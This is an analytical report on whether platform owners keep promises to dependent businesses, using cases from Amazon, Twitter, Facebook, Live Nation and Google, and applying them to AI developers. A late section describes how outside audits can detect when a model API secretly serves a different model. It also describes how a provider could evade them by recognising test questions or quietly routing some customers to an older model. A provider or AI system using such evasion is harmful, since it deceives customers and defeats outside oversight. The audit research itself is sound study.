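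Ten days later, Amazon's general counsel, Zapolsky (2019), wrote to the committee that Amazon did use a product's total sales and search volumes when planning its own brands, but not if only one seller offered the product. He maintained that Sutton's testimony had been accurate. Under this narrower wording, Amazon would break its promise if someone in its private-label business consulted one seller's figures, or the figures for a product that only one seller offered.

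More than 20 former employees of Amazon's private-label business told the Wall Street Journal that people there had used sellers' data to develop competing products. The newspaper's April 2020 account, carried by Fox Business as *Amazon scooped up data from its own sellers to launch competing products*, describes what happened to Fortem, a four-person company in Brooklyn that sold an organiser for car trunks. In early 2019, an employee working on new Amazon products obtained a report with 25 columns of data on the organiser, including sales, advertising costs and Amazon's profit of nearly $4 on each one. Amazon launched three similar organisers that October.

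Fortem accounted for 99.95% of the organiser's sales, and one other seller had sold 17 of the more than 33,000 units. Amazon nevertheless counted the figures as "aggregated", a term it applied to data on any product with two or more sellers. Amazon also said that its own clearance account, which sold Fortem's returned and damaged stock, could count as a second seller. Under that definition, Amazon could study a small company's business in detail without technically breaking its promise.

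Other employees ignored the definition. Some said they asked analysts with wider access to prepare reports, which one called "going over the fence". A former employee who had used the data said, "We knew we shouldn't." They were under pressure because managers had told them that Amazon's brands should grow from about 1% of its retail sales to more than 10% by 2022. Amazon as a whole had much less to gain, because independent sellers would sell less on its site if they stopped trusting it. Those sellers accounted for nearly 60% of the physical goods sold there by value, according to Zapolsky.

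Amazon replied that its policy strictly forbade such use of sellers' data and that it would investigate. According to Fortune (2020), it denied intentionally misleading Congress. In October 2020 it told the committee that one former employee had looked up the two products in the newspaper's report, but had used only aggregate data, as the policy allowed. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chronology of Amazon's Representations and Contrary Facts* lists later reports that cast doubt on this account. Politico wrote that a 2015 internal audit had found 4,700 employees with unauthorised access to sellers' data, and Reuters reported from internal documents that Amazon had used such data to copy products in India. Amazon disputed the reporting but refused to hand over its investigations.

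In March 2022 the committee asked the Justice Department to consider whether Amazon had obstructed Congress, and no prosecution appears to have followed. The case against Amazon rests on leaked documents and the accounts of former employees, and no court has tested it. But the accounts are numerous and fairly specific, and Amazon had records it could have used to answer them. Fortune (2022) reported that in July 2022 Amazon offered the European Commission a binding promise that covered aggregated data as well as individual data.

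Fortem's founders learned about the report on their product only when a journalist showed it to them. A company that builds on a model likewise wouldn't know that the developer's staff had studied its token counts unless someone told it. It might see a similar product appear a few months later, but that alone would not prove where the idea came from.

### How Twitter and Facebook restricted access

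Twitter opened a free API in 2006. Outside companies built many of the apps that people used to read and write tweets, and Twitter had no iPhone app of its own until it bought one of theirs, Tweetie, in April 2010. It had never promised to stay out of that market or to keep the API open for any set period, so developers were relying on an offer it could withdraw.

Twitter withdrew its offer to outside developers in stages. In March 2011 Ryan Sarver, who ran its developer platform, told developers to stop building apps that reproduced the ordinary Twitter experience. In August 2012 Twitter required new apps of that kind to get permission to exceed 100,000 users. Jack Dorsey, its chief executive, apologised to developers in October 2015 for the company's unpredictable behaviour and promised a more open relationship. In January 2023, less than three months after Elon Musk bought the company,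 Twitter cut off the leading outside apps without warning. A week later it changed its developer agreement to forbid substitutes for its own apps.

Outside apps had helped Twitter grow, but they paid it nothing and often did not show its advertisements, which brought in 89% of its revenue in 2021. Their users were therefore worth less to Twitter than users of its own app. Once Twitter had plenty of users, it had little financial reason to keep the developers happy. Dorsey may well have meant his apology, but his promise did not bind Twitter's next owner.

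Facebook's first offer was closer to a real pledge. When it opened its site to outside applications in May 2007, its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told developers they could build their products into the site as deeply as Facebook built in its own. He gave no end date or list of features, but a rule favouring Facebook's products would clearly have contradicted what he said.

Facebook made such a rule in January 2013, when it barred developers from using its platform to export users' data to products that replicated its main features, unless they had permission. The same month, Twitter launched Vine, a short-video app, and Facebook stopped Vine's users from finding their Facebook friends in the app. In emails that a British parliamentary committee published in December 2018, a Facebook manager proposed this on the day Vine launched, and Zuckerberg agreed.

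The following year Facebook gave developers 12 months' notice that applications could no longer collect data about their users' friends. The change ended many applications, but it also protected people who had never agreed to share anything. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of such data later showed how much they had needed that protection. The committee's documents suggest that some favoured companies kept fuller access after the change, though Facebook said the documents gave a misleading picture. As with Anthropic's limits on one of its Mythos models, outsiders may never know whether protecting the public or holding back rivals mattered more.

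Developers had no legal remedy for the broken promise. When the FTC challenged Facebook's treatment of competing apps, a federal judge ruled in 2021 that the company had no general duty to let rivals use its platform.

Zynga, whose games included FarmVille, did better than other developers by obtaining a five-year agreement with Facebook in May 2010. It brought in about 12% of Facebook's revenue in 2011 through fees and advertising. The others had no comparable leverage and relied on Facebook's general policies.

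### Why some promises lasted

The table compares the seven cases. The revenue column counts only money that came directly from the companies the promise protected.

| | Type of pledge | Share of revenue from those protected | Ease of detecting a breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Non-entry | Nearly all | Easy | Kept since 1987 |
| Arm | Non-entry | Nearly all | Easy | Kept from 1991, abandoned in 2026 |
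| Intel | Implied restraint, no public pledge | Little | Hard | Too vague to score |
| Google and Motorola | Equal access | None | Hard | No clear breach before Google sold Motorola |
| Amazon | Data firewall | About a fifth in 2019, from seller fees | Very hard | Broken, according to many former employees |
| Twitter | Open access, with no fixed terms | Very little | Easy | Withdrawn between 2011 and 2023 |
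| Facebook | Equal access | About 15% in 2011, from payment fees | Easy for blocked apps, hard for special deals | Broken from 2013 |

The two promises that protected nearly all of a company's revenue lasted at least 35 years. By contrast, Twitter began to restrict developers within five years of opening its API, and Facebook had openly turned against competing apps within six. This fits the idea that a platform owner keeps its promises to the customers it depends on for revenue.

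Arm and Google fit less neatly with the idea that owners keep promises to the companies that supply their revenue. Arm's licensees supplied its income and still could not hold it to its policy, while Android phone makers paid Google nothing and got roughly what it had promised them. The two cases make more sense if an owner's behavior depends on how much business it would lose by breaking the promise, and how soon. Phone makers could have hurt Google within a year or two by promoting another search engine or operating system. Arm's licensees would have needed much longer to leave, and many had no attractive alternative. Customers who supply a high share of an owner's revenue can usually do it a lot of damage, but only if they can leave.

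The cases cannot separate the effect of depending on customers for revenue from the effect of easy detection. TSMC and Arm depended on the customers they protected and made promises that anyone could check. No company in the table made a hard-to-check promise to customers who supplied nearly all its revenue. Amazon's experience suggests that dependence alone might not ensure that a company keeps such a promise, because the employees who looked at sellers' data were trying to meet their own targets and did not expect the sellers to find out.

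Seven cases are too few to show whether platform owners generally keep voluntary promises, and they are not a representative sample. They are well known because TSMC became very successful, or because journalists and investigators uncovered something embarrassing. A supplier that kept a modest promise for ten years without attracting attention would not appear here, nor would one that broke a promise without anyone noticing. The scores also depend on when the cases are judged. In 2025, Arm would have looked like one of the strongest examples of a kept voluntary promise.

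### Where an AI developer would fall

Anthropic is closer to TSMC's position than its main rivals are, but it is still some way off. Business products bring in 80% of its revenue, but that share includes Claude Code and sales to banks and manufacturers that use Claude internally and would gain nothing from a pledge to application companies. Companies building products on Claude must therefore supply less than 80%, perhaps much less. OpenAI has a huge ChatGPT subscription business, and Google still earns most of its money from advertising, so both depend less on application customers than Anthropic does.

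The share is also likely to change. TSMC sells only manufacturing, so its dependence on its customers can't fall while it keeps its promise. But a model developer that promises only equal access can keep expanding its own products. If those products grow faster than the API, the developer has less to lose each year by treating its API customers badly, as Twitter did once most people used its own apps.

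A promise to stay out of one narrow market would protect only a small part of a developer's revenue. TSMC's policy covers all its customers, whereas a promise to stay out of contract-review software would cover only the companies that make it. If those companies paid Anthropic $200 million a year, as in the earlier example, that would be less than half a percent of its annual revenue at its rate in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic could afford to lose all of that, so it would have a strong financial reason to keep the promise only if breaking it also frightened customers in other markets, such as the coding companies that buy far more from it.

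## Whether platform owners have kept promises a regulator could enforce

A regulator can punish a platform owner for breaking a promise even when the companies the promise protects are too small to hurt the owner by leaving. In the earlier inequality, fines raise D, so they can support a promise even when V, the value of the business at risk, is low. Amazon, Live Nation and Google have all made legally binding promises to treat dependent companies fairly. Live Nation allegedly broke its promise for years, and outsiders still can't tell whether Amazon is keeping its most important one.

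### How a promise becomes binding

In the United States, a company usually makes promises that a regulator can enforce through a consent decree, a settlement that a judge turns into a court order. The Justice Department and the company negotiate the terms, generally without the company admitting that it broke the law. Under the Tunney Act of 1974, the public has 60 days to comment before the judge decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. The judge does not have to determine whether it is the best possible remedy. A reasonable explanation from the government is normally enough for approval, according to the US Department of Justice's *Motion to Modify Final Judgment and Enter Amended Final Judgment* (2020).

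Many decrees last five or ten years. A company that breaks one is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it or order it to compensate the victims. But the government normally has to prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

In the European Union, a company under investigation can offer commitments. The European Commission asks competitors and customers for their views, often demands changes, and then makes the commitments binding without deciding whether the company broke the law. If the company breaches them, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover without proving an infringement of competition law, according to EUbusiness.

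Under either system, the company may have to pay for a monitoring trustee, an independent expert who checks its conduct and reports to the authority.

### Amazon's commitments on sellers' data

The European Commission opened its investigation of Amazon on 17 July 2019, the day after an Amazon lawyer told Congress that the company did not use sellers' data to compete with them. The Commission was mainly concerned about software. According to its *Cases AT.40462* (2022), automated systems made most of Amazon's retail decisions and used data on independent sellers to choose products, set prices and manage stock. Every employee in the retail and marketplace businesses also had technical access to a central system containing individual sellers' figures. Amazon disagreed with the Commission's preliminary conclusions but offered commitments in July 2022.

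The first was a data firewall. Amazon promised not to use sellers' non-public data in its competing retail business, whether through employees or automated systems. This covers aggregated and anonymised data as well as individual figures, so Amazon could not avoid the promise by arguing that the data included a second seller, as it did with Fortem's trunk organiser.

The second concerned the Buy Box, the part of a product page that features one seller's offer. Amazon's own offer won the box at least 80% of the time even when a competing offer matched it on price, seller rating and delivery speed. Amazon agreed to apply the same criteria to everyone and to display a second offer if it differed in price or delivery time. It also agreed to use equal criteria for its Prime delivery programme and to let sellers in the programme choose their own carriers.

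The Commission received 25 responses to its consultation and obtained several improvements to Amazon's commitments. Amazon had to set up controls to audit and monitor its retail staff's access to sellers' data. The trustee got more information about how Amazon chose offers, and sellers and carriers could complain to it. The data firewall and the equal Buy Box criteria last until about mid-2028, and the commitments on Prime and the second offer last two years longer.

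If Amazon fails to comply, it owes 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of the breach. Based on its 2024 revenue of $638 billion, that would be about $87 million a day. Few private contracts could impose a similar penalty.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any breach, but it has not published the trustee's findings. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, had warned in *Commission antitrust decision obliges Amazon to give consumers more choice* that shoppers would benefit only if the Commission monitored Amazon closely. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted similar commitments in November 2023 and approved a trustee, Alcis Advisers, the following February. The CMA's *Investigation into Amazon’s Marketplace* records the appointment but no findings about compliance.

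Some of the commitments are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a product page shows a second offer, and Amazon's *DMA Compliance Report* (2026) confirms that the company still uses the feature. The commitment to equal criteria is harder to check. Amazon says in the same report that it won't feature an offer if it finds the product for less at another reputable shop. This rule may be fair to every seller, but to confirm that, a monitor would need to know how often it excludes Amazon's own offers. Sellers can't check the data firewall because they can't see what information Amazon's pricing software uses. The Digital Markets Act now imposes a similar duty on Amazon with no end date, so the firewall should outlast the commitments.

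### Live Nation's promise not to punish concert venues

Live Nation was America's largest concert promoter in 2009, and Ticketmaster was the largest seller of tickets for major venues. The Justice Department feared that a merged company could protect its ticketing business by withholding concerts from arenas that chose a different ticket company. The department allowed the merger in 2010 under a ten-year decree that banned the company from retaliating against such arenas and from making concerts conditional on the use of Ticketmaster. Live Nation could otherwise use its own business judgement about where to hold concerts.

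In the 2020 motion, the US Department of Justice alleged that Live Nation had repeatedly violated the decree since 2012. The department described six venues, leaving out their names to protect them. At Venue A, a Live Nation promoter attended a meeting about ticketing in 2017 and threatened to withhold concerts. The venue chose another ticket company anyway. Live Nation had expected to hold three or four shows a year there, but held none the following year.

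Venue B also chose a competitor, and Live Nation stopped its roughly weekly discussions with the venue about concerts. A month later, the venue returned to Ticketmaster for unrelated reasons, and Live Nation resumed work because the venue was "back in the family". At Venue E, Live Nation's shows fell by an average of almost 50% between 2011 and 2015. Threats from executives before a fall in bookings make an innocent cause less likely. Live Nation denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

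Live Nation nevertheless agreed to a stronger decree. The US Department of Justice (2020) announced that the court had approved it, and its antitrust chief said that Live Nation "broke the promises they made". The new decree ran until the end of 2025, long enough to cover at least one cycle of most ticketing contracts. It added an independent trustee and let the government prove a breach on the balance of probabilities. Live Nation had to tell venues about the decree at the start of any ticketing negotiation and encourage them to report violations.

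Live Nation had also disputed whether the ban covered concerts themselves or only the services needed to put them on. The revised text covered both and made clear that withholding a single concert could be a violation. The government no longer had to identify which shows a venue had lost.

But the new penalty was small. Live Nation would owe $1 million for each of the two bans it violated in one round of negotiations with a venue. Suppose an arena sells 500,000 tickets a year and Ticketmaster earns a $3 profit on each. A five-year contract is then worth $7.5 million. If a threat secured the contract and violated both bans, the fixed penalties would total $2 million, so Live Nation would still profit even if it were certain to be caught. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to reach $15 million to offset the $7.5 million profit. A judge could add other sanctions for contempt,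 but Live Nation could not know in advance how large they would be.

In May 2024 the Justice Department and a large group of states stopped relying on the decree and sued for a break-up. The trial began in March 2026, and a week later the department settled and let Live Nation keep Ticketmaster. According to *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026), the settlement would extend the ban on retaliation by eight years, limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years, and require Live Nation to give up 13 venues and set aside $280 million for the states' claims. It would also let outside promoters at Live Nation's amphitheatres distribute up to half their tickets through rival platforms.

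Most of the states continued without the department, and on 15 April the jury found for them on every core federal claim. It decided that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised ticketing for major concert venues, and that Live Nation had illegally monopolised large amphitheatres and unlawfully required artists who wanted to play them to use it as their promoter. It also found that fans had paid an average of $1.72 too much per ticket. The verdict suggests that ten years of conduct rules, followed by more than five years of stricter ones, did not make ticketing competitive. But the jury was not deciding whether Live Nation had broken the decree, which had never covered its treatment of artists.

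Live Nation has asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the states did not prove economic harm to venues and that emotion swayed the jury (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nations Demands Judge Overturn Monopoly Jury Verdict*). As of 24 November 2026, the judge had not ruled on that request or on the Justice Department's settlement. A trial over the states' request for a break-up could start in February 2027, and appeals could last into 2028.

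### Google's duty to license flight-search software

Google agreed to buy ITA Software for $700 million in July 2010. ITA made QPX, a program that searches airlines' fares, seats and schedules. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2011) notes that many airlines and travel sites used QPX. Google was preparing its own flight-search service, so it would be supplying companies such as Kayak with software they needed to compete with Google. An AI developer that sells a model to a coding company while launching a coding tool is in almost the same position.

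The Justice Department allowed Google's purchase of ITA on conditions that lasted until October 2016. Existing customers could extend their contracts, and new ones could license QPX on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Google also had to offer customers InstaSearch, a newer ITA product. If Google and a customer could not agree on a price, an arbitrator could choose between their final offers.

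The US Department of Justice described a duty to "continue to license and improve" the technology, so Google could not keep selling an old version while improving its own. Google also had to maintain a strict firewall to keep licensees' information confidential. The judgment let Google withhold experimental software, but the Department included a clause that stopped Google from using this exception to avoid its licensing duty. The exception for unreleased models in the earlier draft pledge would need a similar clause.

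Google launched its flight search in September 2011, and no public enforcement action over the decree appears to have followed. Travel companies kept their access and competed with Google throughout the five years. This is encouraging, but the apparent lack of enforcement is better evidence that Google honoured the licence than that it maintained the firewall, because customers would have noticed immediately if they had lost the licence.

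After the decree expired, Google continued to license the full version of QPX to larger companies. In October 2017 it announced that it would close QPX Express, a version that let small developers pay per search, and it did so the following April. The decree might not have protected QPX Express even if it had still been in force, and Google may have had sound business reasons for closing it, but a small travel startup had no guarantee of supply once the decree ended. The decree also had not required Google to rank rival flight services fairly in its search results, which travel companies complained about for years. Google could therefore honour its duties as a supplier and still use its search engine to win their users.

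### How often conduct remedies work

The European Commission paid for the most systematic study of promises like these. The researchers recorded all 108 of the Commission's non-cartel antitrust decisions from January 2003 to the end of 2022, then examined 12 important cases through documents and interviews with officials, companies and trustees. They assessed 13 remedies, because one case involved two.

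*Study on the effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* (Arenas, 2025) rated whether companies had done what they promised and whether the promises had achieved their purpose. The table counts its ratings, leaving out one conduct remedy that the researchers could not assess.

| Type of remedy | Number | Fully implemented | Fully effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct only | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Structural, or partly structural | 4 | 3 | 2 |
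| Total | 12 | 9 | 5 |

Companies kept their promises in full three-quarters of the time, but fewer than half of the promises fully achieved their aim. Microsoft, for example, complied when the European Commission ordered it in 2004 to offer a version of Windows without its media player. But it charged the same price for both versions, so hardly anyone wanted the one without the player.

*Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies*, the study's final report, concludes that conduct remedies were the least likely to succeed. The numbers are too small to put much weight on that, since one more successful conduct remedy would have made the two types' success rates equal. The ratings also rely partly on accounts from companies with a stake in the cases, though the researchers tried to balance them.

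One successful remedy addressed a margin squeeze. Deutsche Bahn, Germany's state railway, sold electricity to rival train companies but offered discounts that in practice only its own trains received. In 2013 it agreed to a new pricing system without those discounts and let rivals buy electricity from other suppliers. The researchers rated this remedy fully implemented and fully effective. A price list is easy to check, and rivals that could buy elsewhere did not have to rely entirely on Deutsche Bahn to comply.

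The European Commission has appointed monitors less often for conduct commitments than for structural ones, although conduct commitments need them more because, as Khan argued, conduct is harder to check than ownership. *Key Findings From EU Report On Antitrust Remedies*, by Kar, Dewald and Noelanders, counts 38 sets of commitments that concerned only conduct, six that were structural and seven that combined the two. *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?*, published by Wolters Kluwer, reports that every structural case in the study had a trustee, but only about half of the conduct cases did.

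In one case without a trustee, the company formally complied, but the researchers could not verify how fully or how well. All the main companies in the market refused to comment on whether the commitments made any difference. *Fixing the Fix*, a commentary on the study, calls compliance in such cases a "black box". The researchers recommend appointing a trustee by default.

Evidence from mergers is also thin. In 2017 the FTC reviewed 89 of its merger orders from 2006 to 2012 and studied 50 closely. It concluded that the orders on mergers between suppliers and customers had succeeded, but there were only a handful of these, and the FTC was assessing its own work. The economist John Kwoka found in 2015 that prices rose more after mergers approved with conduct remedies than after those approved with divestitures. FTC economists objected that he had too few cases to support the comparison.

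### What separated the stronger promises from the weaker ones

Customers could easily tell whether Google was still licensing QPX or whether Deutsche Bahn had removed its discounts. Whether Live Nation had kept its promise depended on why it had booked fewer concerts at a venue, and it could always offer another explanation. A developer's promise would be stronger if it specified a release date or a price formula instead of fair treatment in general.

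A monitor has to see the relevant data, because some breaches leave no trace outside the company. Amazon's trustee could examine records of who had opened sellers' files, which no seller could do. But Live Nation's experience after 2020 suggests that appointing a monitor is not enough. ArtistDirect's *AEG and Promoter Louis Messina Urge Judge to Reject DOJ Settlement* (2026) reports that the ticket company SeatGeek told the court in 2026 that venues feared losing Live Nation's concerts if they switched ticket companies, and that SeatGeek had offered them "retaliation insurance". SeatGeek competes with Ticketmaster and wants the court to reject the settlement, but its offer would have made little commercial sense if venues had felt safe.

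The venues also show that customers may stay silent even when they know about a violation. Several venues heard the alleged threats directly, yet the government filed its motion about seven years after the first alleged violations. A venue that complained could lose concerts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Amazon's sellers can complain to the trustee, but they may never learn that they have something to complain about. A good complaints system therefore has to give customers enough information to detect violations and protect them from reprisals.

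The cases provide less evidence about penalties, because no authority has imposed one for breaching any of these three promises. Amazon's daily penalty is large enough to influence its decisions, whereas Live Nation's was probably smaller than the profit from a single large contract. The two companies' records so far are consistent with larger penalties deterring breaches, but Amazon's clean record could also mean that nobody has detected a breach.

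### The argument for accepting a promise instead of a break-up

Conduct remedies can take effect sooner. The Justice Department made this argument for its 2026 settlement with Live Nation, saying the deal would help artists and venues much faster than anything the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. A settlement also secures some relief for the authority when it might lose in court, and it keeps the benefits of common ownership. Google could build ITA's software into its own search, for example, while travel sites continued to use it.

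Critics of the settlement say it would leave rivals dependent on Ticketmaster. AEG, a competing promoter that also sells tickets, estimates that Ticketmaster would keep control of about 6,500 of the 7,500 annual events at major venues. Rivals would gain access to only about 170 more events, and would have to sell those tickets through a connection to Ticketmaster's system. AEG calls this a "court-sanctioned platform dependency" and fears that Ticketmaster could charge for the connection and see rivals' commercial data. AEG has an interest in weakening Live Nation, but companies that build on AI models would have much the same worries about an equal-access rule for those models.

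A promise to the government also depends on the government's willingness to enforce it. In October, Live Nation disclosed that it had been in contact with the White House before the settlement, including a February call between President Trump and the company's chief executive. The disclosure does not show that the call affected the terms. State attorneys general had already asked for details of the negotiations, as Law360's *AGs Have 'Significant Concerns' With DOJ's Live Nation Deal* reported, and have since urged the judge to examine the White House talks. Companies relying on a decree would be safer if they could enforce it themselves, or if more than one authority could.

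The settlement has also moved more slowly than the Justice Department hoped. More than eight months after signing it, the department was still waiting for the judge's approval, and the states' break-up trial could be only about ten weeks away. If the states cannot separate Ticketmaster from Live Nation, they still want the judge to order the sale of more venues and impose a conduct rule requiring Ticketmaster to open its API.

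## Whether a breach could be defined and detected in an AI service

Live Nation's venues knew how many concerts they had lost, but a company that builds on an AI model may not know whether it has lost anything. A model's answers vary from one request to the next, and the developer can change the service without announcing it. With a non-entry pledge, the two sides must agree on what counts as competing before anyone can look for a breach, because a general-purpose model can do some of the work of thousands of specialised products.

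### What a non-entry pledge could cover

A developer that had promised to stay out of legal software would clearly break that promise by launching a legal product with its own name, price and sales team. Customers would see the launch, and a court could compare the product with the contract.

Plug-ins are a less clear case. A pledge could stop a developer from publishing or promoting one like Anthropic's legal plug-in, but a law firm could write and share much the same instructions itself. The developer could also train its model to follow the same steps by default, leaving no plug-in to detect.

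The hardest case is a chat model that simply becomes good at legal work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes results on legal tasks that Harvey, a legal software company, keeps private for testing. Fable 5 scored 13.3%, compared with 10.4% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 2.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. As these scores rise, a law firm that subscribes to Claude directly may decide that it no longer needs specialised legal software. But legal software companies also want the scores to rise, because their products improve with the models they are built on, so a pledge that banned the improvement would hurt them.

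Competition authorities often define a market by asking whether enough buyers would switch to another product if the price rose slightly. By that test, a developer could enter the market for contract-review software without launching a new product, if its general assistant became good enough that small law firms cancelled their specialised software. Developers are unlikely to sign a pledge not to compete if they could break it just by improving their models.

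A workable pledge would instead list things the developer will not do. The earlier draft covered advertising, separate charges and sales teams. The new list could also forbid contract-review templates in the chat product, models trained specifically for contract review, and sending engineers to law firms to set up the assistant for that work. Law firms would notice the templates and the engineers, but detecting the special training would require the developer's records. The list could cover dedicated products and the developer's own plug-ins, but not the model's general ability.

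The list would also have to apply to every release, because a product can change shortly before launch. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, citing The Information, Anthropic invited Figma and Canva to be partners weeks before it launched Claude Design, then added so many features just before the release that the product competed directly with theirs. Figma withdrew, and its chief executive, Dylan Field, later said that Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications". If Anthropic had owed Figma six months' notice of a competing product, they could have disagreed about whether the notice period began with the original plan or with the added features. A notice clause should therefore require a list of features and treat any major addition as a new launch.

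### Checking for equal access

An equal-access pledge needs no market definition, but to detect a breach, customers have to know what access the developer's own products receive. They can see only part of that from outside.

| Possible difference | What a customer can check | What only the developer's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Older or weaker model | Whether answers have changed since an earlier test | Which model answered each request |
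| Slower answers | Its own waiting times | Which requests went to the front of the queue |
| Lower usage limits | Its own limits and rejected requests | How much capacity the developer reserves for itself |
| Later access | Public launch dates | When product teams first used the model |
| Model kept for internal use | Almost nothing | Whether the model exists and who uses it |

Researchers have worked mostly on the first row. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers from an API with answers from a trusted copy of the same model. The test sends about 25 prompts to both, roughly ten times each. If the API is running the right model, its answers should resemble the trusted copy's answers as closely as those resemble one another. The test measures resemblance by counting matching characters or tokens, position by position, then calculates how often chance alone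 would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save computing power. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the versions Meta had published, some by more than a different model would have.

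A provider that expected an audit could make detection much harder. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the same kind of test did no better than chance when a quantised copy supplied only a fifth of the answers. They also noted that a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the proper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns against treating a pass as proof of honest service, since the test covers only the answers it samples.

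Newer methods are better at finding partial substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tests models by asking for random numbers and strings, because each model's answers follow a distinctive pattern. When a cheaper model handled 30% of requests, the audit detected it 85% of the time on average, among pairs of models that were different enough to test. It falsely flagged services that had made no substitution 1.7% of the time.

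*API-TAIL* (2026) measures how unlikely each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It adjusts for innocent differences in settings, which tend to shift all the answers together, then counts the answers that are still unusually unlikely. In 13 of 16 experiments, 200 requests gave it at least a 69% chance of detecting that another model had written 10% of the answers. It wrongly flagged services that used only the advertised model no more than 6.9% of the time.

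When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform under ordinary user settings, *API-TAIL* never detected it at 10% substitution and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. This failure is especially relevant to equal access because a developer that wanted to favour its own coding tool might give the tool the new version and quietly send some customers' requests to the old one.

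All of these methods also need a trusted reference, and *API-TAIL* needs the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for Claude. A customer could compare today's API with answers it saved last month, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but a difference would show only that the API had changed, not whether Claude Code had changed too. A direct comparison between the API and Claude Code would show differences even if the model were identical, because Claude Code adds its own instructions and tools to each request. Innocent differences are also common between providers. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of providers offering the same model, and 14 pairs differed for technical reasons such as quantisation.

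### How many tasks a fair comparison takes

A customer may care less about wording than about whether the model still solves its users' problems. Suppose the model solves 70% of a set of programming tasks when it serves the developer's own product and 65% when it serves outside customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need this many tasks in each arm of the comparison:

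n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.70 − 0.65)² ≈ 1,370

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80% targets. The second bracket measures how much pass-or-fail results vary by chance, and the last bracket is the size of the gap. If each task cost $4, as the ten-round repair described earlier did, the two arms would cost about $11,000 together. Detecting a ten-point gap would take about 350 tasks per arm, while detecting a 2.5-point gap would take about 5,400. Running the same tasks in both arms could reduce these numbers somewhat.

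A large application company could afford that, but it would have to finish testing before the developer released another model. It would also need to guard against false alarms. If 100 customers each ran this test once a month on an honest developer, about five a month would find a difference, and half of those would conclude that customers were getting the worse service. If a contract awarded damages based on one such test, honest developers would regularly have to pay.

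Anthropic's results show that a real difference between two services can be hard to detect from test scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. The two have the same weights, but in 20.9% of Fable's trials a safety filter passed the rest of the task to the weaker Opus 4.8. Reliably detecting the 3.7-point gap from scores alone would take about 1,360 trials per model, three times the 445 that Anthropic ran for Mythos 5. Anyone notified each time the filter acted could detect the difference by counting the notices.

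Worse service also does not prove favouritism. Earlier in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly made changes that reduced the performance of its own product, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

### Models the developer keeps for itself

No test of an API can find a model that the developer has not released. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* estimates, from the earlier launch of the first Mythos model, that Fable 5 reached the public at least two months after Anthropic finished training it. Anthropic used the underlying model extensively in the meantime. On the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic published an example of a product engineer using Mythos 5 to add an option to two of Claude Code's tools, so at least one person working on Claude Code had the new model before ordinary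 customers did.

A developer has to test its models before releasing them, and programming is a good test. But a coding company could receive Fable 5 on the same day as Claude Code's users and still be months behind, because Anthropic's engineers had already used the model to improve Claude Code. An equal-access clause that covered only launch dates would not address this head start. A broader clause could restrict access to unreleased models to research and safety staff, with a short period for product teams to prepare a launch, and an auditor could check the access records.

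Confidential computing could help prove that two products use the same model. It runs software in a sealed part of a chip, and the chip signs a digital fingerprint of the code and weights inside. If responses to Claude Code and to customers came with the same fingerprint, customers would know that the same model had served both, without seeing the weights. Cai and colleagues tried this with a small model on a single chip. Throughput fell by less than 3% when the system handled 64 requests at once, although answers took 16% longer to begin.

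Customers would have to trust the chip's maker, and the developer would have to adopt the system. The sealed software would also have to handle every step between receiving a request and passing it to the model. Otherwise the developer could add an instruction such as "answer briefly" to customers' requests before they reached the sealed software, without changing the fingerprint. Even a perfect system would not show which requests waited longest or whether the developer was running a better model elsewhere.

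### What a data firewall can prove

A developer's logs contain the instructions a customer wrote for the model and may have spent months perfecting, as well as the requests users had to repeat because the first answer was wrong. Anthropic normally deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, unless it needs them for longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. Some businesses have negotiated zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not store their inputs and outputs, though it still keeps any files they upload until they delete them.

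In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring businesses that used its most capable models, including Fable 5, to let it keep their data for 30 days, even if they had a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic said that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that discards each exchange immediately will miss it. That reason is plausible, but the rule gave a possible competitor more of its customers' data.

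Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative the company announced in September 2026. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse a rolling window of traffic, but they send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then needs staff to handle the warnings. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

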